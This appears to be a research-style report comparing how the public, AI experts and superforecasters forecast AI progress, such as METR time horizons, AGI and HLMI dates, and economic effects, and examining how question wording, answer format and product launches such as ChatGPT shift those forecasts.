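One question used a measure from METR, an organization that gives AI models software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. Panelists forecast the longest 80% horizon as of the end of 2026 and the year in which a model would first reach eight hours.

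| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The three groups nearly agreed about 2026 but disagreed about later years. Panelists who answered in the last few days had some help with the near-term question, because METR reported a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed. But that model was just as relevant to the eight-hour question, on which the public's forecast was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'.

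The medians imply very different rates of progress after 2026. All three groups expected the horizon to at least double in the eight months from April to December. After that, the public's median has it growing from 3 hours to 8 hours by the end of 2037. That is about 1.4 doublings in 11 years, or nearly eight years per doubling. The experts and superforecasters both have 1.2 doublings left to reach 8 hours, which take four years in the experts' median (a little over three years per doubling) and two years in the superforecasters' (about 20 months per doubling).

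Every group's medians imply a slowdown, and the public's imply something close to a halt. Perhaps few people hold that view, since the figures come from two separate questions and the person in the middle on one need not be in the middle on the other. Respondents may also have answered the question about years without checking it against their forecast for December. The comparison still suggests that the groups disagree less about the current pace of AI than about whether it will continue.

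The same wave included a question about AGI, defined much more strictly than in most polls. The system had to be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it could cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. That agreement could lag behind the system's arrival, so a forecaster might expect AGI somewhat earlier than the year they entered.

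The superforecasters and the experts both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public, so the eight-hour question is the clearest comparison of all three groups' dates.

If we include the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100, the experts' 50% date falls between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 by linear interpolation. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance conditional on arrival before 2100 reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065.

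This calculation assumes that the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. A log-normal curve through the same two points, counted from 2026, rises faster at first and gives 2056 instead of 2057. The calculation also treats the group's medians as the views of a single person. If the experts who were most confident that AGI would arrive also expected it soonest, the median of the experts' individual 50% dates could be several years away from 2057. With the same 80% chance, the superforecasters' overall date must also be later than 2047.

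### Forecasts of the economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found much smaller differences between the groups. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI company employees, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and members of the public were paid $30 or $40. Fewer than a third of those invited finished, so the public sample consists of people willing to spend a working day on forecasts.

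Respondents divided 100% among three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can. In the "rapid" one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

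As in LEAP, the public gave the rapid scenario more weight than the specialists did, averaging 18.1% against 14.0% for economists and 12.6% for superforecasters. But the public also gave the slow scenario slightly more weight than economists did, 40.8% against 38.6%, so overall it did not expect faster progress than they did. The moderate and rapid scenarios together received 61% from economists, 59% from the public and 55% from superforecasters.

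The groups' forecasts of economic growth were also close. For 2025 to 2029, every group's median was 2.4% or 2.5% a year. For 2045 to 2049, the medians were 2.5% among economists and superforecasters, 2.8% among the public and 3.0% among AI experts, a group that combines the company employees and policy researchers.

The groups differed more when they had to assume the rapid scenario. Economists then expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, superforecasters 4.0%, the public 4.5% and AI experts 5.3%. The labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. In this scenario, economists expected it to fall to 55.0% by 2050, while the public expected 57.7%.

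Growth forecasts are a poor guide to anyone's AI timeline, because people with very different views about AI can forecast the same growth. The economists thought at least moderate AI progress was more likely than not, yet their growth forecasts stayed near the recent trend. They explained that new technologies take decades to spread, and that an aging population, trade conflicts and shortages of energy and chips could offset the gains. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than about how soon such AI would arrive.

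### Forecasts of subjective experience

The public and researchers gave almost the same answers to one question about AI's distant future. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 825 US adults from Prolific, in May 2024. Both groups estimated when an AI system would have subjective experience, defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

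As in ESPAI, some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and others gave years for fixed probabilities. These were the medians:

| Question | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such AI existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
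| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

The two groups' 50% dates matched in spread as well as in median, with the middle half of the answers in each group running from 2034 to about 2100. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the two formats, they found no significant difference between the groups' 50% dates.

The groups did differ at the extremes. The public gave a higher chance than researchers that AI already had subjective experience, and also a higher chance that it never would (a median of 25%, compared with the researchers' 10%). People who had to name years could not answer "never", so the shared date of 2050 hides this disagreement and makes both groups look more confident than they were that such AI will arrive.

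Respondents who had named years also guessed each group's median answer for the 50% date. Each group thought the other expected such AI sooner. The actual median was 2050 for both, but the public guessed that researchers would say 2035, and researchers guessed that the public would say 2040. Both groups guessed their own median almost exactly. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the public again thought researchers expected such AI sooner. Researchers' median guess was the same for both groups, though their average guess was higher for the public.

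The agreement may not extend to forecasts of what AI can do. AI researchers know how the systems work but are not necessarily experts on consciousness, so they may have had little relevant knowledge that the public lacked. The study is more informative about how a survey's design affects the public's dates. In the 2023 AIMS survey, Americans who expected sentient AI put it ten years away, while Dreksler and colleagues' respondents put subjective experience 26 years away. The second survey's definition should have led to an earlier date because it was broader, covering perceptions as well as good and bad feelings. The samples and format also differed, so the comparison can't show why the date was later.

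### An earlier survey with the opposite result

Non-experts expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than experts did in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). In January and February 2017, Walsh surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news. He asked each group when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which he defined as a computer that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is easier to achieve than the milestone of the same name in ESPAI.

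| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The readers' 50% date was 22 years earlier than the AI experts'. Readers also thought more jobs were at risk of automation within two decades. From a list of 70 occupations, they picked an average of 36.5, compared with 31.1 for AI experts and 29.0 for robotics experts. Across the survey, people who named earlier dates for machine intelligence tended to list more occupations.

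The readers Walsh surveyed were far from representative of the public, though he took his results as evidence that the public's expectations needed dampening. About 85% of the readers had a degree, and 36% lived in Australia. They found the survey through a link in an article about an AI program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players. The article also discussed how many jobs machines might take. People who clicked on that link were probably more interested in AI than most, and they had just read about one of its successes.

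The experts' dates also depended on who took part. Walsh compares his results with a 2012–2013 survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI about a similar milestone. The respondents' median date for a 50% chance was 2040, almost the same as that of Walsh's readers, so the two expert samples were about as far apart as Walsh's AI experts and his readers. The largest group in the earlier survey had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and Walsh suspected that researchers in that area were inclined to expect it early.

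Even so, all of Walsh's respondents saw the same description of the milestone, and the readers named much earlier dates. Giving everyone a definition does not by itself make non-experts more cautious than experts. LEAP's questions also differ from Walsh's in that most are about a quantity that people can look up within a few years, and many include its current value.

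## How much of the gap comes from what the words mean?

People who agree about how AI will develop can still give different dates for AGI if they define it differently. This could explain why the American public's median date for AGI in 2023 was 2025, while researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. The questions differed a great deal, and in surveys of researchers, a change of wording can go with a shift of decades. But the groups also disagree about precisely defined outcomes, and wording can't explain that disagreement.

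### The definitions side by side

The 2023 AIMS supplement gave respondents only the bare terms. Other surveys described their milestones, but set very different standards.

| Question | How well AI must perform | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (AIMS, 2023) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| All jobs (Sweden, 2024) | As well as humans in all types of jobs | Included | Not stated |
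| HLMI (ESPAI, 2023) | Better than human workers at every task | Included | Below that of human workers |
| Full automation of labor (ESPAI, 2023) | Better than human workers in every occupation | Included | Below that of human workers |
| HLMI (researcher survey, 2019) | Better than the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Included | Not stated |
| AGI (Metaculus) | Meets four conditions | Robotics included | Not stated |
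| AGI (LEAP, 2026) | Better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | At most five times that of human labor |

The questions also differ in what counts as arrival. ESPAI told researchers to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. The Swedish survey gave no such instructions, so a respondent could reasonably answer "never" because nobody would accept a robot as a priest. LEAP's question requires the system to be on sale and most of the panel to agree that it qualifies.

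A detailed definition can still miss what people care about. 80,000 Hours argues that the Metaculus definition is both too strict and too loose. It requires general robotic skills, which lag behind other abilities, so AI might do most remote work before it qualifies. But the definition doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could qualify while being unable to do most remote jobs.

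The definition in LEAP's spring 2026 survey is slightly uncertain because the Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI in two ways in the same post. The main text has the version in the table, while a footnote describes a commercial system that "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote sets a higher standard of skill but has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation, so either version could come true first. Panelists probably saw the main text's version, since the post applies their 80% forecast to "this definition" just after giving it. But the post doesn't reproduce the full question, so there is some doubt about what the experts' 2050 date refers to.

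### One future, four dates

To see how much definitions can matter, suppose everyone expects the same hypothetical future. In 2026, chatbots can talk fluently about almost anything. By 2031, AI outperforms top professionals in every desk job but costs ten times as much. In 2033, it costs five times as much. In 2041, robots can do every manual job as well as people, but at a higher price. In 2046, machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

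| Definition | Date |
|---|---|
| AGI, to someone who means a fluent chatbot | 2026 |
| AGI as LEAP defined it | 2033 |
| All types of jobs, as in the Swedish survey | 2041 |
| HLMI | 2046 |

The dates span 20 years, even though everyone agrees on what will happen. The Metaculus date could fall before or after 2033, depending on whether robotics or long projects prove harder.

Real respondents don't adjust their dates so consistently when the definition changes. For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the definition of HLMI from every task to more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and compared machines with the median paid worker. The researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same statistical method to a 2016 survey that used the strict definition, the date was 2058. The milestone was 41 years away in the 2019 survey and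 42 years away in the 2016 survey, and the two forecasts did not differ significantly.

Researchers may have come to expect later dates between 2016 and 2019, which would have hidden the effect of the easier definition. Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people who had answered the strict definition in 2016 to answer it again, and the group's date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, that change was not statistically significant either. The results fit either a moderate effect of the definition or researchers paying little attention to the difference between "every" and "more than 90%".

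LEAP's AGI forecast is another case in which an easier target did not bring an earlier date. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as people, yet its experts' median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, is slightly later than ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI. LEAP's comparison with 90th-percentile professionals and its requirement that panelists agree may have pushed the date back. The two surveys also polled different kinds of experts.

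### All tasks and all occupations

The largest known difference between two wordings is within ESPAI. Besides HLMI, Grace and colleagues asked about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which they defined as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

| ESPAI, 2023 | 10% chance | 50% chance |
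|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | 2027 | 2047 |
| FAOL (all occupations) | 2037 | 2116 |

Counting from 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 4 years and a 50% chance within 24 years. For FAOL, the figures were 14 and 93 years, so full automation was between three and four times as far away at both probabilities. The 50% dates were also far apart in earlier years, by 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

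The dates for the two milestones should nearly coincide. A surgeon examines patients, decides whether to operate, performs the operation and talks to the family. Coordinating these tasks is also a task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, no part of the surgeon's job needs a person. FAOL looks slightly easier in one respect, because its definition requires only that suitable machines "could be built". In the invented future above, both milestones arrive in 2046.

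Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it. More people answered the HLMI question (1,714) than the FAOL question (774). But the survey assigned many of its questions at random to keep each questionnaire short, so a difference in who answered is unlikely to explain a 69-year gap.

80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may picture people continuing to work as priests, for example, after AI has become better at every task. Both definitions exclude such cases, because respondents were instructed to ignore the advantages of being human. Some may have overlooked the instruction, or found it harder to follow when picturing a whole job. 80,000 Hours also suggests that respondents may not have thought carefully about the questions.

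Only the HLMI question also told researchers to assume that science continues without major disruption. That difference could explain most of the gap only if those answering the FAOL question thought that wars or economic collapse would probably delay automation for decades.

The questions that came before FAOL seem a more promising explanation. Researchers first gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for that too. Occupations can't all be automatable until the last one is, so the researchers had already committed themselves to a late date before they reached FAOL. Researchers who answered about HLMI were not similarly prompted to think of the hardest task, and may have pictured typical ones.

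If this is right, the FAOL answers may have involved more careful thought, and 2047 may be too early as a summary of what researchers believe. Another result from the survey supports the earlier date. Researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. When Grace and colleagues projected that pace forward, the median area reached human level in 19 years, much closer to HLMI's 24 years than to FAOL's 93. But people's own research areas may be progressing faster than areas such as robotic plumbing. Measuring how much the earlier questions affect the FAOL answers would require a version of ESPAI that asks about FAOL without them.

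Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that asking about jobs made their Swedish respondents more skeptical too. They did not test another wording on a comparable group, so this is a guess.

### Naming a year or giving a probability

Forecast dates can change with the form of the question even when the definition stays the same, as they did between ESPAI's two formats. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019, when asking respondents for years instead of probabilities made timelines 57% shorter. Because both surveys assigned the format at random, these results are better evidence of a wording effect than the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

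People who doubt that HLMI will ever exist may be part of the reason. Suppose a researcher gives it a 15% chance within 10 years, 25% within 20 years and 40% within 50 years, and thinks that if it hasn't happened by then it never will. The researcher can easily give these answers when the survey fixes the years, and the fitted curve reaches 50% more than 50 years away. A researcher with the same beliefs who has to name a year for a 50% chance can honestly answer only "never" or an absurdly large number. Some will probably write something like 60 years instead, and then feel obliged to choose a date not much later for 90%. This would shift the curve earlier, though neither survey tested the explanation.

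Trends over time can be more reliable than the dates themselves. In 2022, the combined answers from the two formats placed HLMI 37 years away. A year later, even the format with later dates gave 34 years, so researchers' expectations had clearly moved earlier. Whether the question asks about HLMI or FAOL affects the trend more than the format does. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, while the date for FAOL moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164. The two questions therefore support different conclusions about whether researchers were becoming more optimistic.

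### Swedes who expect superintelligence but not robot workers

Without a shared definition, people can also give answers that seem to contradict one another. In the Swedish survey, 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28.4% expected computers or robots to do all types of jobs as well as humans. At least one respondent in 20 must have expected uncontrollable superintelligence without expecting machines that could do every job. The share could be much higher, because some of those who expected machines to do every job may not have expected uncontrollable superintelligence.

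The dates make this look less strange. Adding up the periods that respondents chose gives the share of the whole sample that expected each development by a certain point:

| Expected within | AI doing all jobs | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| 15 years | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| 20 years | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Ever | 28.4% | 33.9% |

For the next 15 years, more Swedes expected AI to do all jobs than expected superintelligence, which is the order most specialists would predict. The shares were about equal at 20 years, and superintelligence had the larger share only among people who thought it was further away than that. Among respondents who gave dates for both, those who expected one late usually expected the other late too. The correlation was 0.70, the highest for any pair of the survey's six scenarios.

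A person can hold both views without contradiction. "All types of jobs" includes physical jobs that may be hard for robots and jobs for which people may always want a human, and the Swedish survey did not tell respondents to exclude the latter. Someone who thinks AI will never be a good priest, for example, can still fear losing control of it.

Some respondents may also have used the superintelligence question to express worry about AI in general. In the group most inclined to expect uncontrollable superintelligence, the estimated chance of expecting it was 65%, close to the chances of expecting mass unemployment (70%) and serious harm to democracy (69%). In the largest group, all three were between 11% and 21%. People who expect one bad outcome may have good reasons to expect the others, but we would also see this pattern if they were reacting to how threatening each statement sounded.

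The survey of Americans raises a similar problem because it left its terms undefined. The public's medians put AGI before human-level AI, but the Sentience Institute points out that, as Metaculus words its questions, human-level AI is the easier of the two. The same names refer to different things, so the difference in order doesn't show that Americans and Metaculus users have different theories of how AI will develop.

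### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Even a long description doesn't guarantee that people answer the same question. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would, in 2030, choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match, but the institute's report originally presented the experts' 23% for the rapid scenario as a probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explains why the two differ.

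The difference can be large. Suppose a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. If it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose it anyway, because people interpret the descriptions differently. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the average vote they expect:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Suppose someone with the same opinion of the panel answers 23%. This implies that they give rapid progress only about a 4% chance, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% comes to about 23%. The answer equals the person's own probability only if they expect everyone on the panel to choose the rapid scenario when it comes true and nobody to choose it otherwise, or if the errors they expect from the panel cancel out.

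Few panelists are likely to have done this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, with no reminder at the end that it was about votes, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. If many others gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original report may have been close to what they believed. But the answers don't show which question each person had in mind.

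The institute corrected the three passages in its report that described the result. According to the new wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the state of AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The researchers defended asking about votes, arguing that there may be no objective way to decide in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", whereas LEAP can count votes and reward accurate forecasts. They also said the problem did not greatly affect their results, since several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. The critic accepted that the error affected only one of 18 questions, but replied that it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole. The post recommends asking people directly for their probability of each scenario, and adding a question about the panel, which LEAP could score.

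The commenter on the post who first noticed the problem objected to the scenarios themselves. In the "slow" scenario, household robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030, though slowly and with occasional help. Metaculus users at the time did not expect a reliable general-purpose household robot until mid-2032. A panelist who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario describes could still choose it as the best match, but the commenter worried that calling such advances slow would make the faster scenarios seem more likely. Giving some panelists a different set of scenarios would test whether the label has this effect.

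Everyone saw the same three descriptions, so any effect of the "slow" label matters more for the overall level of the forecasts than for the comparison between groups. Confusion about votes and probabilities is a bigger problem for the comparison, since experts and the public may have misread the question at different rates. The public's figure for the rapid scenario was only three points above the experts', and that small gap is therefore weak evidence that the public thinks rapid progress is more likely than experts do.

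### How much can wording explain?

Wording and format could explain much of the 22-year gap between the American public's date for AGI and the researchers' date for HLMI. Replacing AGI with human-level AI, a closer match to HLMI, moves the public's median from 2025 to 2028 and reduces the gap to 19 years. AIMS respondents also had to name a number of years, and researchers who answered in a similar way put HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, which reduces the gap to 12 years. HLMI is still much harder to reach than what many people probably mean by human-level AI, because it requires machines to do every physical task and be cheaper than workers. In the invented future above, physical work and lower costs add 13 years to the date for LEAP's AGI.

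These adjustments show that wording and format can close the gap, but not that they caused it. A better test, which AIMS did not run, would give half of a public sample the term "AGI" without a definition and the other half the definition of HLMI. The size of the gap also depends on which of the researchers' answers we use. With the FAOL date of 2116, it would be 91 years instead of 22.

People disagree about timelines even when they use the same definition. 80,000 Hours compares three groups of forecasters who all used the Metaculus definition of AGI. The superforecasters in the 2022 XPT tournament gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030, and in January 2025 Metaculus users gave it a 25% chance by 2027. Some of this 20-year spread probably reflects progress in AI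 between the forecasts, and the rest could come from who took part. The experts and news readers in Walsh's 2017 survey also shared a definition, and their forecasts differed by 22 years.

Wording is an even weaker explanation for outcomes that people can measure. In spring 2026, LEAP's public panelists expected an AI model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2037, seven years later than the experts and nine years later than the superforecasters. A looser idea of "eight hours" or "80%" could not have led anyone to give an earlier date. The gap on such a precise target suggests that vague terms are not the whole reason the groups disagree. The public gave the latest date for this target, even though it had given the earlier date for undefined AGI.

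People can misunderstand precise questions too. LEAP's researchers excluded a question about students' use of AI from their analysis because so many respondents had misread it. But confusion about the measure is unlikely to explain the difference over eight-hour tasks, because the public and the experts nearly agreed when they used the same measure to forecast the end of 2026.

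## Do product launches and demonstrations change what people expect?

People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily think of examples of it. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, and it could explain why the public has named early dates for AGI. A chatbot that writes a wedding speech is a more memorable example of machine intelligence than a higher score on a benchmark people have never heard of.

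Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the heuristic in *Availability* (1973). In one experiment, people heard a list of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. In another experiment, 152 people considered five consonants, including K and R, that appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. For most of the five, 105 people thought the first position was more common. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place.

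Those experiments were about how common things are, but John Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) tested expectations about the future. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did, and the same was true for Ford.

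If the same thing happens with AI, timelines should shorten suddenly after a big launch, and more among the public than among researchers, who usually read about an advance before it becomes a product. But a launch also gives people information about what AI can do, so a careful forecaster might expect AGI sooner too. Shorter timelines after a launch are therefore weak evidence for the availability heuristic. A larger shift among the public would be better evidence. A finding that a vivid product changes forecasts more than a dry report of the same abilities would be better still.

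### Before and after ChatGPT

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compares two waves of responses, one from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and one from after. Among Americans who expected sentient AI, the median estimate of the time until it arrived fell from ten years in late 2021 to five years in spring 2023.

Part of that drop comes from the passage of time. Someone who consistently expected sentient AI at the end of 2031 would have answered ten years in the first wave and about eight and a half in the second. In calendar terms, the median moved from late 2031 to spring 2028, about three and a half years earlier.

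Even this change may not have been real. Pauketat and colleagues report that it was not statistically significant, while a separate Sentience Institute summary lists significantly shorter timelines on two of the survey's questions. The two may disagree because Pauketat and colleagues corrected for the large number of comparisons they made.

The survey also changed how people entered their answers. In 2021, respondents typed 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and −1 if they thought it already was. The 2023 survey swapped the two codes. If someone typed 0 without reading the instructions closely, their answer was left out of the 2021 median, which excluded "never", but pulled the 2023 median down. Carelessly typing −1 would have had the opposite effect, but that seems a less natural mistake. Nobody has estimated how many people made either mistake.

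Answers to other questions about sentient AI changed less. The average likelihood people gave to sentient AI within 100 years rose from 60% in 2021 to 64% in 2023, a statistically significant increase. The share of Americans who thought sentient AI already existed rose from 18% to 20% over the same period, then fell to 17% in late 2024, so any effect ChatGPT had on this belief did not last.

Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 survey answers and combined scores from 2021 and 2023, and only nine changed significantly. People felt more threatened by AI and were more inclined to believe that existing systems could think analytically. They also reported seeing more stories and news about AI. News coverage of AI increased at the same time as people began using chatbots, so it is unclear from the survey which of the two affected their answers.

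Researchers' forecasts changed as well. ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 round. The date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier in that round. Researchers also revised many forecasts for individual tasks. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027, and a year later they expected it by 2025. 80,000 Hours points out that AI could arguably already do this in 2023, and concludes that researchers were as surprised by ChatGPT and similar models as everyone else.

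The researchers' expected date moved by more years, but the public's expected wait shrank by a larger proportion. The public's wait for sentient AI halved, while the researchers' wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. The milestones also differ, and a person can be impressed by a chatbot's abilities without thinking that it has feelings. These results don't support the prediction that the public would react more, but they don't clearly refute it.

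We also don't know what changed the researchers' minds. By the time they answered the survey in October 2023, they had seen both ChatGPT and GPT-4, a considerably more capable model, and their new dates could be a reasonable response to GPT-4. ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier systems, but much of its ability was not new, since OpenAI had finished training the model behind it in early 2022. A large reaction to ChatGPT alone would therefore suggest that a vivid demonstration can sway even specialists.

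However, ChatGPT can't have created the gap between the groups, because the gap is older. A survey published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in January 2019 found that Americans expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than researchers did. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* notes that a pilot survey using the researchers' definition gave similar results. Walsh's news readers also predicted earlier dates than the experts did in 2017. Earlier successes, such as programs that beat champions at Go and poker, could have influenced those answers, but no chatbot like ChatGPT was available then.

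### Repeated polls

Polls that repeat a question at short intervals could show whether expectations jump after launches. Such polls are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026), which tracks two of the few, both by YouGov. One of them asks roughly 1,000 American adults twice a year whether robots are already more intelligent than humans, will be in the future or never will be. YouGov asked this question on June 30, 2022, and again on January 5, 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release (Our World in Data, *Robots smarter than humans now*, 2026).

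The timing is good, but respondents don't give a date, so the tracker can only detect people who switch between "never", "in the future" and "already". With samples this small, a change of up to about four percentage points between two waves could also be chance.

In one year's poll of Americans by the polling company Public First, 56% believed that AI would reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s. In the next year's poll, 55% did. The share barely changed after a year of new AI products, and because the deadline stayed the same, the passage of time doesn't distort the comparison as it does in AIMS.

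### The year to spring 2026

LEAP offers the best comparison, because it asked all three groups the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists divided 100% among levels of impact that AI might have by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, and a technology of the decade is at level 7, one of the century at level 8 and one of the millennium at level 9. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives a person's expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages:

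| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The public's rise is equivalent to moving only 7 points. In 2025, superforecasters most often picked "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome, but by 2026 they most often picked "technology of the century". The share of experts who thought "century" was most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

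This is the opposite of what the availability heuristic predicts. The public moved least, even though it started lowest on the scale and had the most room to move up. Over nearly the same period, more Americans were using AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who had used it to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026.

The LEAP result has several limits. The institute's post gives no significance tests for the changes, and most individual forecasts moved by less than one level. The question was also about AI's impact rather than when it will arrive, so a member of the public could have come to expect AGI five years earlier but still doubt that it would change society much by 2040. People who have taken part in several long forecasting studies may also react less to a new product than ordinary Americans do.

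Launches don't always shorten forecasters' timelines either. On Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away. But 80,000 Hours notes that in the year to February 2026, the dates by which users gave AGI a 25% and a 50% chance both slipped by two years, to 2029 and 2033. AI companies released many new models that year, and users may have found them less impressive than expected. If so, launches can also lengthen timelines.

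### Are people surprised by the pace?

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that a slight majority of Americans say AI is moving faster than they expected, and TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is* puts the figure at 51%. In a May poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) also found a figure of 51%, but this was the share who were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society. YouGov did not ask whether progress had been faster than expected.

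The Quinnipiac figure is nine points higher than the one from an earlier Public First poll. Public First surveyed 2,052 American adults after ChatGPT's release and found that 42% thought recent progress had been faster than they expected and 6% thought it had been slower. Different companies ran the two polls, so the difference may not mean that surprise has grown.

The surprise seems to conflict with the early dates in AIMS, because if the typical American in 2023 expected AGI by 2025, progress up to 2026 should have been disappointing. But many people may not have held those dates firmly, or may have meant something modest by AGI that they think has arrived. People also remember their past expectations poorly, which makes their answers about surprise less reliable. The question doesn't measure whether people who were surprised then changed their forecasts.

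Attitudes toward AI have shifted more clearly. In the May poll, 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast, compared with 49% in the 2023 AIMS supplement. Only the earlier survey let people say they were unsure, though. Among those who gave an opinion in 2023, about 60% said "too fast", so the comparable rise is closer to 11 points than 22. Most adults still held this view in the fall (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

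Americans have also grown more worried about work. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in the year to March 2026. Over almost the same months, LEAP's public panelists barely changed their forecasts of AI's impact. The samples differ, but recent events seem to have affected how Americans feel about AI more than how far they expect it to advance.

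### Demonstrations and hands-on use

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which people saw an AI demonstration and then estimated when AGI would arrive. A simple study could randomly assign people to watch a video of a robot cleaning a kitchen, read a written account of the same robot's abilities, or see neither, and then ask all three groups to give a date for the same defined milestone. If the video group gave earlier dates than the reading group, the vividness of the video would be the likely reason, because both groups would have the same information. Walsh's 2017 survey of people who had just read about a poker program's victory is no substitute for such an experiment, because it had no comparable group who hadn't read about it.

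A demonstration can also mislead people about what AI can do. In 2016 Tesla published a video of a car that seemed to drive itself through a town and park. The director of Tesla's Autopilot software later testified that the car had followed a route mapped in advance and that drivers had taken control during test runs, Reuters reported in January 2023. One test car hit a fence while trying to park.

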